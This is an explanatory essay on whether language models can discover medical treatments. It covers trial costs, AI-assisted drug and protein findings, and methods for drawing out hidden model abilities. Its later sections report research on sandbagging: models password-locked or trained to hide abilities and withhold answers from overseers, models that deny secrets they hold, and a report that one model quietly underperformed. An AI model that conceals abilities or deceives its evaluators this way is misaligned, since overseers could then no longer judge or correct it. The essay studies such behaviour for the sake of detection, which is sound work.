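METR saw no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to make a program faster or better by some numerical measure. The seven series it examined included the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has gained steadily at about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the time needed to train a small language model called nanoGPT. AI had made five contributions to the nanoGPT record, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

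METR suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws, partly out of fear.
- Some problems may be harder for language models than others.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially improvements to their own AI systems.
- Some of the data may be too poor to show an acceleration.

Easy checking is a natural fifth hypothesis, though it is not on the list. A computer can confirm that an attack on a program works or that a proof is valid, and progress in both fields has sped up. Optimisation has not sped up in the same way, yet its results are also easy to check. Timing a run shows whether nanoGPT trains faster, and Stockfish's testers play 20,000 games with each new version. METR observes that problems scored by a single number are usually easy to validate. So easy checking can't be enough to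 speed up discovery, although it may be necessary.

The hypothesis could still hold for nanoGPT if AI companies have made progress in secret, but that explanation is less convincing for Stockfish. People may also have already found most of the easy improvements in these well-studied problems. METR's data include no medical discoveries, so they don't test whether slow, expensive checking is what holds back cures.

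### How much a better ranking would save

People who expect models to find cures can reasonably reply that not every proposal needs a trial. A model could rank the proposals first, and doctors could test only the best.

Testing a drug through the end of Phase 2 costs about $17 million on average, assuming the usual 47% of drugs go on from Phase 1. Testing all 10,000 proposals that passed the check would cost about $170 billion, and Phase 1 alone would need about a million volunteers. If a model could rank the cure among the top 100, testing only those would cost about $1.7 billion, which a large drug company could afford. But the ranking would then be a second check that has to reject 99% of the wrong proposals that passed the first, and it can do that only with evidence that the first check did not use.

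The savings are smaller for the drugs that companies test now, because chemists and biologists have already chosen them from a much longer list. The next table shows how many drugs have to enter Phase 1 for each approval and what their trials and reviews cost, based on Chancellor's success rates and the costs from Sertkaya and colleagues. It leaves out laboratory work and the cost of capital.

| Effect of the ranking | Drugs entering Phase 1 per approval | Cost per approval |
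|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | $434 million |
| Phase 1 success rises to 75% | 9.4 | $395 million |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 7.5 | $307 million |
| Every drug succeeds | 1 | $120 million |

Even with a perfect ranking, more than a quarter of the cost would remain, and the successful drug would still have to go through its trials.

The second row is close to what has happened so far. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that drugs developed with AI at small companies passed Phase 1 75% of the time in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. The AI drugs did no better than the others in Phase 2, and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. The group of AI drugs was small, and industry-wide success rates had not changed.

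Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target in the body that biologists already knew about. That may produce safer drugs, which would help in Phase 1, without showing whether the target matters to the disease. Phase 2 is more likely to reveal that. Based on the table's figures, the improvement in Phase 1 alone saves about 9%.

History also suggests that cheaper candidates don't lead to more cures if the ranking stays poor. Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold.

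They measured the quality of a test by the correlation between its scores and the results in patients, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In their model, when good drugs are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 often improves the precision more than screening ten times as many candidates. If the correlation is very low, screening more candidates hardly helps. They suggest that a good laboratory test soon leads to good treatments, so the diseases that still lack good treatments are the ones with poor tests. This hypothesis would explain why so many Alzheimer's drugs failed.

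Language models could repeat the pattern by making proposals easier to produce without improving the ranking. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the result to fast cars waiting at a slow toll booth, with Phase 2 trials as the toll booth. Elicit also thinks drug companies may soon have more plausible ideas than they can test in patients.

However, a real cure would be easier to recognise than most drugs. Trials are large mainly because most drugs help only somewhat, and a small benefit is hard to tell from luck. Suppose only 1% of patients with some disease recover without treatment. If a proposed cure is useless, the chance that all five patients in a trial recover is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion. If a million useless proposals were each tested this way, the chance that any of them would pass is about one in 10,000, so trials of five patients each could pick out a real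 cure from a million proposals.

This works best for a disease that progresses quickly and almost never goes away by itself. Somebody also has to choose which proposals to test on patients, because testing 10,000 proposals on five volunteers each would require 50,000 people, and nearly all of them would take something useless or harmful.

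## What language models have found in medicine so far

Researchers have tested some language models' medical proposals in the laboratory, mostly on human cells and proteins. The results are evidence about whether a model can derive something new, but weaker evidence about what its weights contain, because the models usually had help from search engines, specialised software or human experts.

### Google's AI co-scientist

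Google's AI co-scientist is a system of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, and others criticise them. A model then judges the hypotheses in pairs, and the system improves the winners and repeats the process. Google first described the system in February 2025. The journal Nature published the full account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, in May 2026.

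In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and cancer specialists chose which ones to test. Several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. One was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug that Maiti and colleagues had already tried in 2019, with little benefit, in patients whose leukaemia had a mutation in a RAS gene. The system also proposed KIRA6, an experimental compound with no earlier evidence in this leukaemia, and it too slowed the cells' growth.

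A second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can end in liver failure. Researchers asked the system which epigenetic changes might drive the disease. Epigenetic changes affect which genes a cell uses without altering the genes themselves. Experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses, and the system identified drugs for their targets. The researchers tried these drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Gottweis and colleagues report that drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

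To judge this success rate, we need to know how often other drugs work in the same organoids. The liver study, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested 25 drugs. Five clearly reduced scarring, including three already known to do so. If a fifth of plausible drugs work in these organoids, there is about a 10% chance that at least two of three picked at random would work. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

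One of the two successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of cancer. In the organoids, a protein that promotes scarring changes how cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced these changes by 91%. These changes are one step toward scarring, so the result doesn't mean that vorinostat reduced scar tissue by 91%.

Much of the evidence for vorinostat had already been published. A review, *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, describes a 2021 study in which Özel and colleagues gave the drug to a line of scar-forming human liver cells. The cells moved less, and their collagen genes became less active. Another group had reduced liver scarring in mice with a related drug, givinostat. The system therefore picked out, from a large literature, a drug already known to act on scar-forming cells. The experiment then showed that the effect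 also occurs in more realistic tissue.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe a system of the same name, from the research organisation FutureHouse, that suggests experiments and also analyses their results. They tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, in which cells at the back of the eye gradually die and patients lose their central vision. The researchers began by giving Robin the name of the disease.

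1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten ways in which the disease might do its damage, each with a laboratory test. A model compared these in pairs and ranked them. The winner concerned a layer of cells that swallow waste from the eye's light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that make them swallow more.
2. It then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drugs, which a model also ranked.
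3. The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, increased swallowing.
4. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632 and which Japan has approved for glaucoma, another eye disease.

Cells given ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75 times as much in a human analysis. Both analyses found an effect, but they differ on whether it is large. Analysts of such data have to decide which signals come from healthy single cells and discard the rest, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that people make this choice differently.

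The paper's abstract calls ripasudil "a novel treatment" for the disease, which goes well beyond the evidence. The cells spent an hour with the drug and then three hours with fluorescent beads. The researchers used the beads in place of real waste from the eye because they had them to hand. This experiment doesn't show whether ripasudil would slow the loss of sight. Poor swallowing might also be a result of the disease rather than a cause, as thick blood might have been in Raynaud's. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers want animal or other preclinical tests, followed by clinical trials.

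Ghareeb and colleagues traced the source of Robin's idea and found that its search had turned up a single paper in which Y-27632 helped cells from human donors swallow more. Other papers reported that these cells swallow poorly in people with macular degeneration. Scientists had also suggested drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease, in which blood vessels grow where they should not. Robin's contribution was to connect these findings, much as Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's.

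The paper gives a reason to expect more finds like this. The cancer drug dabrafenib can also protect hearing by blocking a protein called BRAF. By 2010, researchers had described how dabrafenib blocks BRAF, but they learned of its effect on hearing only about ten years later, by testing many drugs without a theory, although in principle someone could have deduced it.

Robin's success is still poor evidence about what a model's weights contain. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, but those models got the paper about Y-27632 from a search and might have failed without that search. Humans also did all the laboratory work and wrote the detailed instructions that the software needed to analyze the data reliably.

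### A language model trained on cells

In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced a result from C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion weights. Its developers made C2S-Scale by further training one of Google's open models on data from tens of millions of cells. They turned each cell's data into a "cell sentence", a list of its genes' names in order of activity. *Single-cell multi-omics and machine learning for dissecting stemness in cancer* explains that this lets a language model read and write biological measurements as if they were text.

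The task was to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Tumour cells display fragments of protein on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells recognise them by these fragments. Many tumours display too few. A signalling protein called interferon increases the display, but some tumours contain too little of it. Dubach's *Google Discovers New Cancer Therapy Pathway* quotes Google as saying it wanted a drug that strengthens the signal only where some interferon is already present.

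The researchers had the model predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, both with and without a low level of interferon. Google said 10% to 30% of the drugs the model picked out already had support in the literature. The others included silmitasertib, which companies had already tested in cancer patients for different reasons. In human cells of a type not in the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, but together with a low dose of interferon it raised it by about 50%. Google said nobody had reported this effect before.

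This case comes closest so far to extracting an answer from a model's weights. The model did not look up a paper about the effect, and searching through 4,000 drugs took little compute. But it had been trained on direct measurements of cells, which no chatbot trained mainly on text would have in the same form. The developers also supplied the most important part of the question, the idea that a useful drug should act only in the presence of interferon.

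Dubach wonders whether C2S-Scale predicts gene activity better than much simpler statistical models. If a simple model trained on the same cells would also have picked silmitasertib, the prediction would have come mostly from the cell measurements, and the original language model's medical knowledge would have mattered little. A single confirmed drug also does not provide a success rate, since the others on the list might have failed.

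### Proteins designed with language models

Many modern medicines are proteins that attach to a target in the body and block it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and there are about 10^65 possible chains of 50 amino acids. Almost none of them would attach to a given target. A designer usually chooses a shape that fits the target and then looks for a chain that will fold into that shape.

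In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can do some of this work with reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five human targets, and a partner company made and tested 322 of them. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results by target. In total, 35 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, more than half of them to IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

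GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialised program called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two other specialised programs predicted which designs would work before the laboratory made any. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the combined system. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares it with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. That comparison is rough because the two projects had partly different targets.

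Anthropic took another approach three months earlier and let its models operate the specialised programs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked on 16 targets for 24 to 48 hours at a time. The models researched each target, chose where on its surface the binder should attach, installed and ran the design programs, and submitted 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories measured the results, but one target clumped together and gave no usable measurements.

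| Task | Source of the shape | Source of the amino acids | Designs tested | Share that attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins (OpenAI) | GPT-6.2 | Specialised program | 322 | 11% |
| New binding loops for small antibodies (OpenAI) | Existing antibodies | GPT-6 model | 182 | 70% |
| New sequences for parts of medical antibodies (OpenAI) | Existing antibodies | GPT-6 model | 272 | 66% |
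| New small proteins (Anthropic) | Specialised programs | Specialised programs | 1,320 | 27% |

The high rates in the middle rows come from an easier task, in which the model started from an antibody that already attached to the target and had to change it without spoiling it. With no such starting point, Claude's success rate was more than twice that of GPT-6.2. The targets differed, so this does not show which model is better, but it fits the other evidence that general models still lack some of the specialised programs' skill. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted a protein's complete shape from its amino acids, it scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2, a program built for the purpose, scored 0.93.

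Claude also did well against human designers. In an earlier open competition for one target, RBX1, 9 of 245 designs attached to it. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 attached, and the best did so about 12 times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory measured them side by side. Claude had a 16,000-word prompt, about a third of it scientific guidance from experts, and a library of papers and past results. Anthropic had refined the rest of the prompt over several trial runs so that Claude could work for two days without getting stuck.

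The computing budget for 14 targets was only $50,000, or about $3,600 per target, excluding the cost of running Claude and of the laboratory work. At that price, a model can propose proteins for every target that biologists find interesting. But attaching to a target is only the first step toward a drug, and Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how potent or toxic its designs were. People also chose all the targets in both projects, and even a perfect protein will not cure a disease if its target turns out not to matter in that disease.

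OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes work from 2025 with a small version of GPT-4o that the company had trained for protein engineering. The model redesigned two proteins that help to turn adult cells back into stem cells. Together they have about 10^1000 possible variants, and academic teams had tested only a few thousand variants of one of them. Some of the model's versions switched on markers of stem cells more than 50 times as strongly as the natural proteins. Like C2S-Scale, the model had learned from large amounts of biological data, so its success is weak evidence of what models trained mostly on text can do.

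### Rentosertib and the number of approved cures

The best-known drug from AI, and the one with the best results in patients, is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. The result is promising but uncertain, because each of the four groups had only about 18 patients and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. According to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a website that tracks such drugs, a Phase 3 trial with 320 patients began on 9 September 2026. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, so full results cannot arrive before autumn 2027.

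Rentosertib is weak evidence about language models because other kinds of software found it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how Insilico chose the target, a protein called TNIK. Its software combined a search for patterns in published text with several other sources of data and calculated each target's chance of success. Separate programs trained on chemical structures then proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested dozens of them. The published text contributed to the choice of target, but no one obtained the drug by questioning a language model, and nobody has shown that one could have named the molecule.

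Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Takeda has applied to the FDA to sell it for psoriasis, a skin disease, and expects a decision in early 2027. The drug's developers used physics-based computer simulations, and biologists already knew the target. The drug controls symptoms but doesn't cure psoriasis.

As of late November 2026, no approved cure had come from a language model. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* checked FDA approvals up to that month and found no drug discovered by any kind of AI, including language models. The website is anonymous, but its count agrees with the one AIAIAI.FYI gave for October. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, which sometimes causes confusion, but most of them help doctors read scans.

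A count of approvals could miss some successes. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a disease that is not on its label, as Fajgenbaum did for himself with sirolimus. A doctor who got such an idea from a chatbot might help a patient without applying to the FDA. Trials are also slow. A drug that a language model proposed in 2023 would normally still be in trials, so the lack of approvals is only weak evidence that the models' ideas are bad.

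### Asking for discoveries that people have already made

A quicker way to test whether a model can derive a treatment is to take one whose training text ends at a certain date and ask it for something that people discovered later. If a model trained only on text written by the end of 1985 proposed fish oil for Raynaud's, it would have repeated Swanson's discovery, and researchers could check the answer without a new experiment.

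That test doesn't work on today's models, even with instructions to ignore everything after 1985, because their training data includes text about Swanson's work. Training a new model only on older text avoids most of this problem, but later knowledge can still get in. A web page may keep its original date after it is rewritten, and an old book may have a modern introduction. If the model can search the internet, it may find the answer there. The wording of the question can also reveal part of the answer. For example, asking about the effect of diet on Raynaud's already excludes most of the wrong answers.

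Even a small risk of such leaks can spoil the test, because successes without a leak are rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answer leaked into the training text, in which case the model will certainly give it, and that without a leak the model has a 2% chance of working it out. If the model gives the right answer, the probability that it came from a leak is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02), or 85%. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text exists from before 1986 than from before 2026, so a model trained only on the older text would probably also be worse at reasoning.

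Some researchers use unpublished discoveries instead of old text to test models. In 2025, a team at Imperial College London led by José Penadés gave Google's co-scientist a question that the team had just answered in its laboratory. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, some of which help bacteria resist antibiotics, spread between species. Within two days, the system ranked the team's unpublished answer first. The pieces of DNA travel in virus-like shells and can use tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria.

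The final result was secret, but parts of it were already public. New Scientist reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team, which already described the pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate places. This makes the result less impressive as a work of imagination, but it is still a good example of the deduction Patel asked about. The team also knew which question was worth asking, and that it had an answer.

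Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict the results of new studies. In 2024, Luo and colleagues showed models pairs of summaries of recent neuroscience studies, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts and 50% for guessing. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the summaries and found none. The models therefore seem to have learned patterns that experts use less well. But choosing between two results is much easier than proposing a treatment.

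In the 2026 tests, leaks may have helped the agents that replayed 20 drug development decisions and raised some of the scores in OpenAI's protein work. On one test of predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and a specialised program scored 50%. OpenAI notes that its models may have memorised some of the answers, because the structures were public.

Laboratory tests of new designs are much less vulnerable, because nobody could have published the results beforehand. A model could still copy a known protein and change it slightly. To prevent this, Anthropic instructed Claude to remove designs that resembled known proteins before it chose the final 30.

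### What the successes leave out

The record so far supports the weak claim. Language models have helped produce several hypotheses that were at least partly new and that experiments on cells then confirmed. All of them are still far from becoming treatments, but the weak claim requires only that some succeed. Ripasudil and vorinostat may have a better chance than most candidates because doctors already prescribe them for other conditions.

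Even a successful treatment would not show how much the discovery depended on knowledge in the model's weights. Someone could test this by running the co-scientist or Robin with and without its search engine and comparing the two lists of drugs. If ripasudil appeared on both, the model would at least have contained the relevant facts. If it appeared only on the list made with the search engine, the result would support using models to read the literature, but not the idea that they already contain treatments.

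A positive result in cells is also easy to get by testing many drugs. The researchers who worked with Robin tested 15 candidates over two rounds. If each had a 10% chance of improving the cells' behaviour in the dish while doing nothing for patients, the chance of at least one such result would be 79%. Announcements usually concern the best candidate, which is also the most likely to have benefited from luck. Researchers and companies have little reason to publicise a model's failed ideas, and nobody knows how many there are. Shanehsazzadeh is an exception because he published the outcome of every design with a usable measurement, including the complete failure on one of the 15 targets.

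For the strong claim, the choice of diseases matters even more than the choice of drugs. The strong claim requires a cure for whichever disease someone names, but researchers tend to pick diseases that have a good laboratory test and that existing drugs might plausibly help. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin propose treatments for ten other diseases to show how widely the system applies. Laboratory results for all ten would be better evidence about the strong claim than another success with a single disease, because they would include any failures.

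## Measuring from outside what a model could do

If Robin's proposals for the ten other diseases all failed in the laboratory, the models behind it might still be able to produce better ones. Failures show only that certain methods did not bring out an ability, perhaps because nobody asked in the right way or the search stopped too soon. A success is much more informative, because a model that writes a working program it could not have copied or guessed is able to write that program, however often it failed before. It is therefore much easier to establish a minimum for what a model can do than a maximum.

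*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a user may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

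### What a run of failures rules out

As in the formula for pass@k, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce 1,000 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. But if the rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including a success. So after a failed search, we can't rule out that a second search of the same size would probably succeed.

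How much the failures should change someone's mind depends on what they thought beforehand. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can produce a certain treatment, and that if it can, its success rate is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. A thousand failures practically rule out the 1% rate but are no evidence against the lower one. The chance that the model can produce the treatment therefore falls only from 10% to about 5%.

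The 3/n limit also applies only to the prompt and set-up that produced the failures. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three leading models for short stories and for practical advice about problems such as a missed deadline. None of the 300 answers solved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. The rule gives an upper limit of 1% for the rate of such solutions, and Shigemura's slightly different formula gives 1.2%. But when he asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 attempts. The study is small, and he classified all the answers himself. His second prompt also named what he was looking for, which a person looking for an unknown cure can't do.

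Finally, the rule assumes that someone recognises every success. If a check recognises only one in ten right answers, 1,000 apparent failures are consistent with a success rate of about 3%. For an untested treatment, nobody knows which answers to count as failures.

### Better prompts, tools and more computation

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for a hidden ability, and it can change the quality of a model's answers. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, cited by Greenblatt and colleagues, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. If a new prompt gets a better answer, the model was capable of giving it, unless the prompt revealed the answer or the model got it right by chance.

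Tools and extra computation can reveal more of what a model could do, but the results then reflect the whole system, not just the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe gains from computation at the time of use, from software built around a model, and from restricted assets such as classified data. One technique for using more computation let a model with only 4 billion weights perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Similarly, a developer who tested a model without a drug company's private results might underestimate what the company could do with it.

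Because such additions keep appearing, Goemans and colleagues consider the absolute limit of what a model can do "an increasingly elusive target". They report that developers more and more often ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. That question can be answered, at least in principle, and it is the one that matters to someone with a limited budget who is trying to help a sick relative.

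### What an 82% improvement means

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the usual tests miss. They gave 21 models the questions from 16 tests, ten times each, and calculated how well someone could do by always choosing the best model or the best answer. The table compares this with the best single model's score on each test.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
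|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 82.4% | – |
| Perfect choice of model for each question, one attempt | 88.8% | 54% |
| Perfect judge, one attempt from each model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Perfect judge, ten attempts from each model | 95.2% | 82% |

The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is misleading. The 82% is the average reduction in errors across the tests, while accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points. On a test of medical calculations, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 96.6%. The average cost per question rose from $0.17 to $9.34, mostly because of two tests in which models carried out long tasks.

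The result also depends on a judge that is always right and free to use. Fowler and colleagues state this assumption, and they could simulate such a judge because every question had a known answer. The model made 210 attempts at each question, so lucky guesses could also count as successes. GPQA Diamond, one of the tests, gives four options per question, so even random guessing would almost certainly produce the right letter at least once. Guessing can't explain the gains in programming, where the answers had to run correctly.

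Real methods of choosing do much worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested programs that pick a model for each question, and several, including a commercial one, did no better than always using the best single model. These programs choose before seeing any answers, so they correspond to the 54% in the table rather than the 82%.

### Fine-tuning can reveal an ability or teach it

Researchers can measure how well a method finds hidden abilities if they hide one themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure how much ability was hidden by using the password, and then tried to recover that ability without the password.

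Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that needed long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model usually stayed well below its full ability, regardless of the number of examples.

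Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any good examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a right answer that could be rewarded.

Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the locks a year later in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by combining passwords with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen inputs. On programming tasks, the resulting model resisted prompts but not fine-tuning (recounted in Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

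These experiments all began with models known to have a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which were hiding an ability, and a second team had to judge each one. Using prompts, transcripts and internal activity, the second team judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest models. Unrelated prompts sometimes raised the honest models' scores as much as they raised the scores of the other two. One honest model was a small model padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected better from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

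Fine-tuning on one worked example per task fully restored the hidden abilities, but the team ran out of time to try it on the task where one of the two models had a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues later tried it on that task, and the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, and training also raised one honest model's score on science questions by 10 points, so the size of a gain from training is a poor measure of how much was hidden.

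In noughts and crosses, training on one example brought most of the models close to a perfect score, whether or not they had been hiding anything. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the training taught the models moves they could repeat to win every game. Limiting the training to a few weights would not fully prevent it from teaching the answer, since even a few weights can store a drug's name.

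Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a way to fine-tune a model without any outside answers. Their program searches for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for each of many statements, that gets a high score on this formula:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets the weight of this measure. A contradiction is, for example, two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The researchers then train the model on the labels the search found.

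The method worked as well as training on the correct labels on tests of truthfulness and mathematics. It identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. But it did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality.

This method seems well suited to an unsolved disease because it needs no known answers. It could help if the model already distinguishes treatments that work in patients from treatments that medical authors write about favourably. Otherwise, the search might find a consistent set of labels for the wrong idea. Wen and colleagues could tell success from failure because they had the correct labels for their tests, which nobody has for an unsolved disease.

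### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally instead of its answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, like the one behind the internal scores in *Inside-Out*. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four small models to predict whether a question calls for outside information, for calculation and for an action such as a booking. The probes got all three right for 92% to 95% of the questions, while the models did substantially worse when asked directly. So a model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reliably express, although this experiment was about what a question needs, not whether the model knows the answer.

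A successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing it with a control task that has random labels, which the probe can learn only by memorising them:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that with selectivity this low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on what the model represents. Even a selective probe may mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that it can pick up information the model doesn't use to do its task.

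A failed probe is also weak evidence. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed linear probe shows that the information is not available in that simple form at the point where the researchers looked. It may be present in another form or at another layer.

To train a probe to recognise effective treatments, researchers would need many treatments with known results. The probe could then rank untested drugs for a disease, but researchers would need a control experiment to find out how much of any success came from the model and how much from the known results.

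### Planted secrets and natural ones

A hidden fact may be harder to find than a hidden skill. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide three kinds of information. One model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it, another followed coded instructions without revealing them, and a third acted on the user's gender but denied knowing it. The training text never stated the word or the gender, so those models inferred them from examples. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

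The most successful methods either supplied the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With direct questions about the secret, these methods led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the instructions and the gender, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. All the methods largely failed on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

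Reading internal activity helped with the other two secrets, though less than the best prompts did. It worked poorly on the word because a model can refuse to answer without processing the word. Reading activity may miss a useful stored fact for the same reason. If a question about Raynaud's doesn't lead the model to fish oil, its activity may show no sign of fish oil.

Planting a secret can also leave traces that make it easier to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the word and the gender contained only examples related to those secrets, and methods that read internal activity worked unrealistically well on the word. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples. They suspect that secrets that arise in ordinary training are more spread out through a model and harder to extract. Their guessing model was also told what kind of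 secret to look for.

Concealment can arise without anyone planting it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some work without saying so. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese companies had trained to censor political subjects. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes gave true ones, which showed that they had the information.

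Several methods got models to state more true facts, including showing a model 16 truthful answers on other subjects and fine-tuning it to be honest in general, but none removed all the false answers. This test was also easier than searching for a cure, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and marked the answers using facts from an uncensored model.

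In October 2026, Finke and colleagues built a test model that was harder to unlock, because a method that works on easily unlocked models may fail on others. They wanted the model to withhold only the answers that a weaker overseer could not find, and to keep withholding them when testers tried to elicit them, while still having those answers. The task was to find faults in program code, and before the model was trained to withhold answers, it found 71% of the harder faults. The table shows the share that testers recovered from an ordinary password-locked version and from the new one.

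| Method | Password-locked model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of prompts from another model | 39% | 0% |
| Brief training on unrelated conversations | 31% | 3% |
| Very brief training on a weaker model's answers | 61% | 8% |

The new model's private thinking still named the right fault about as often as the original model's did. Testers who saw only its answers could easily have concluded that it lacked the ability. Longer training on unrelated conversations recovered 40% of the faults, but training beyond that made the output incoherent. Training can also damage the ability it is meant to reveal. The same brief training on conversations cut the original model's success rate from 71% to 32%, although that model was not hiding the ability.

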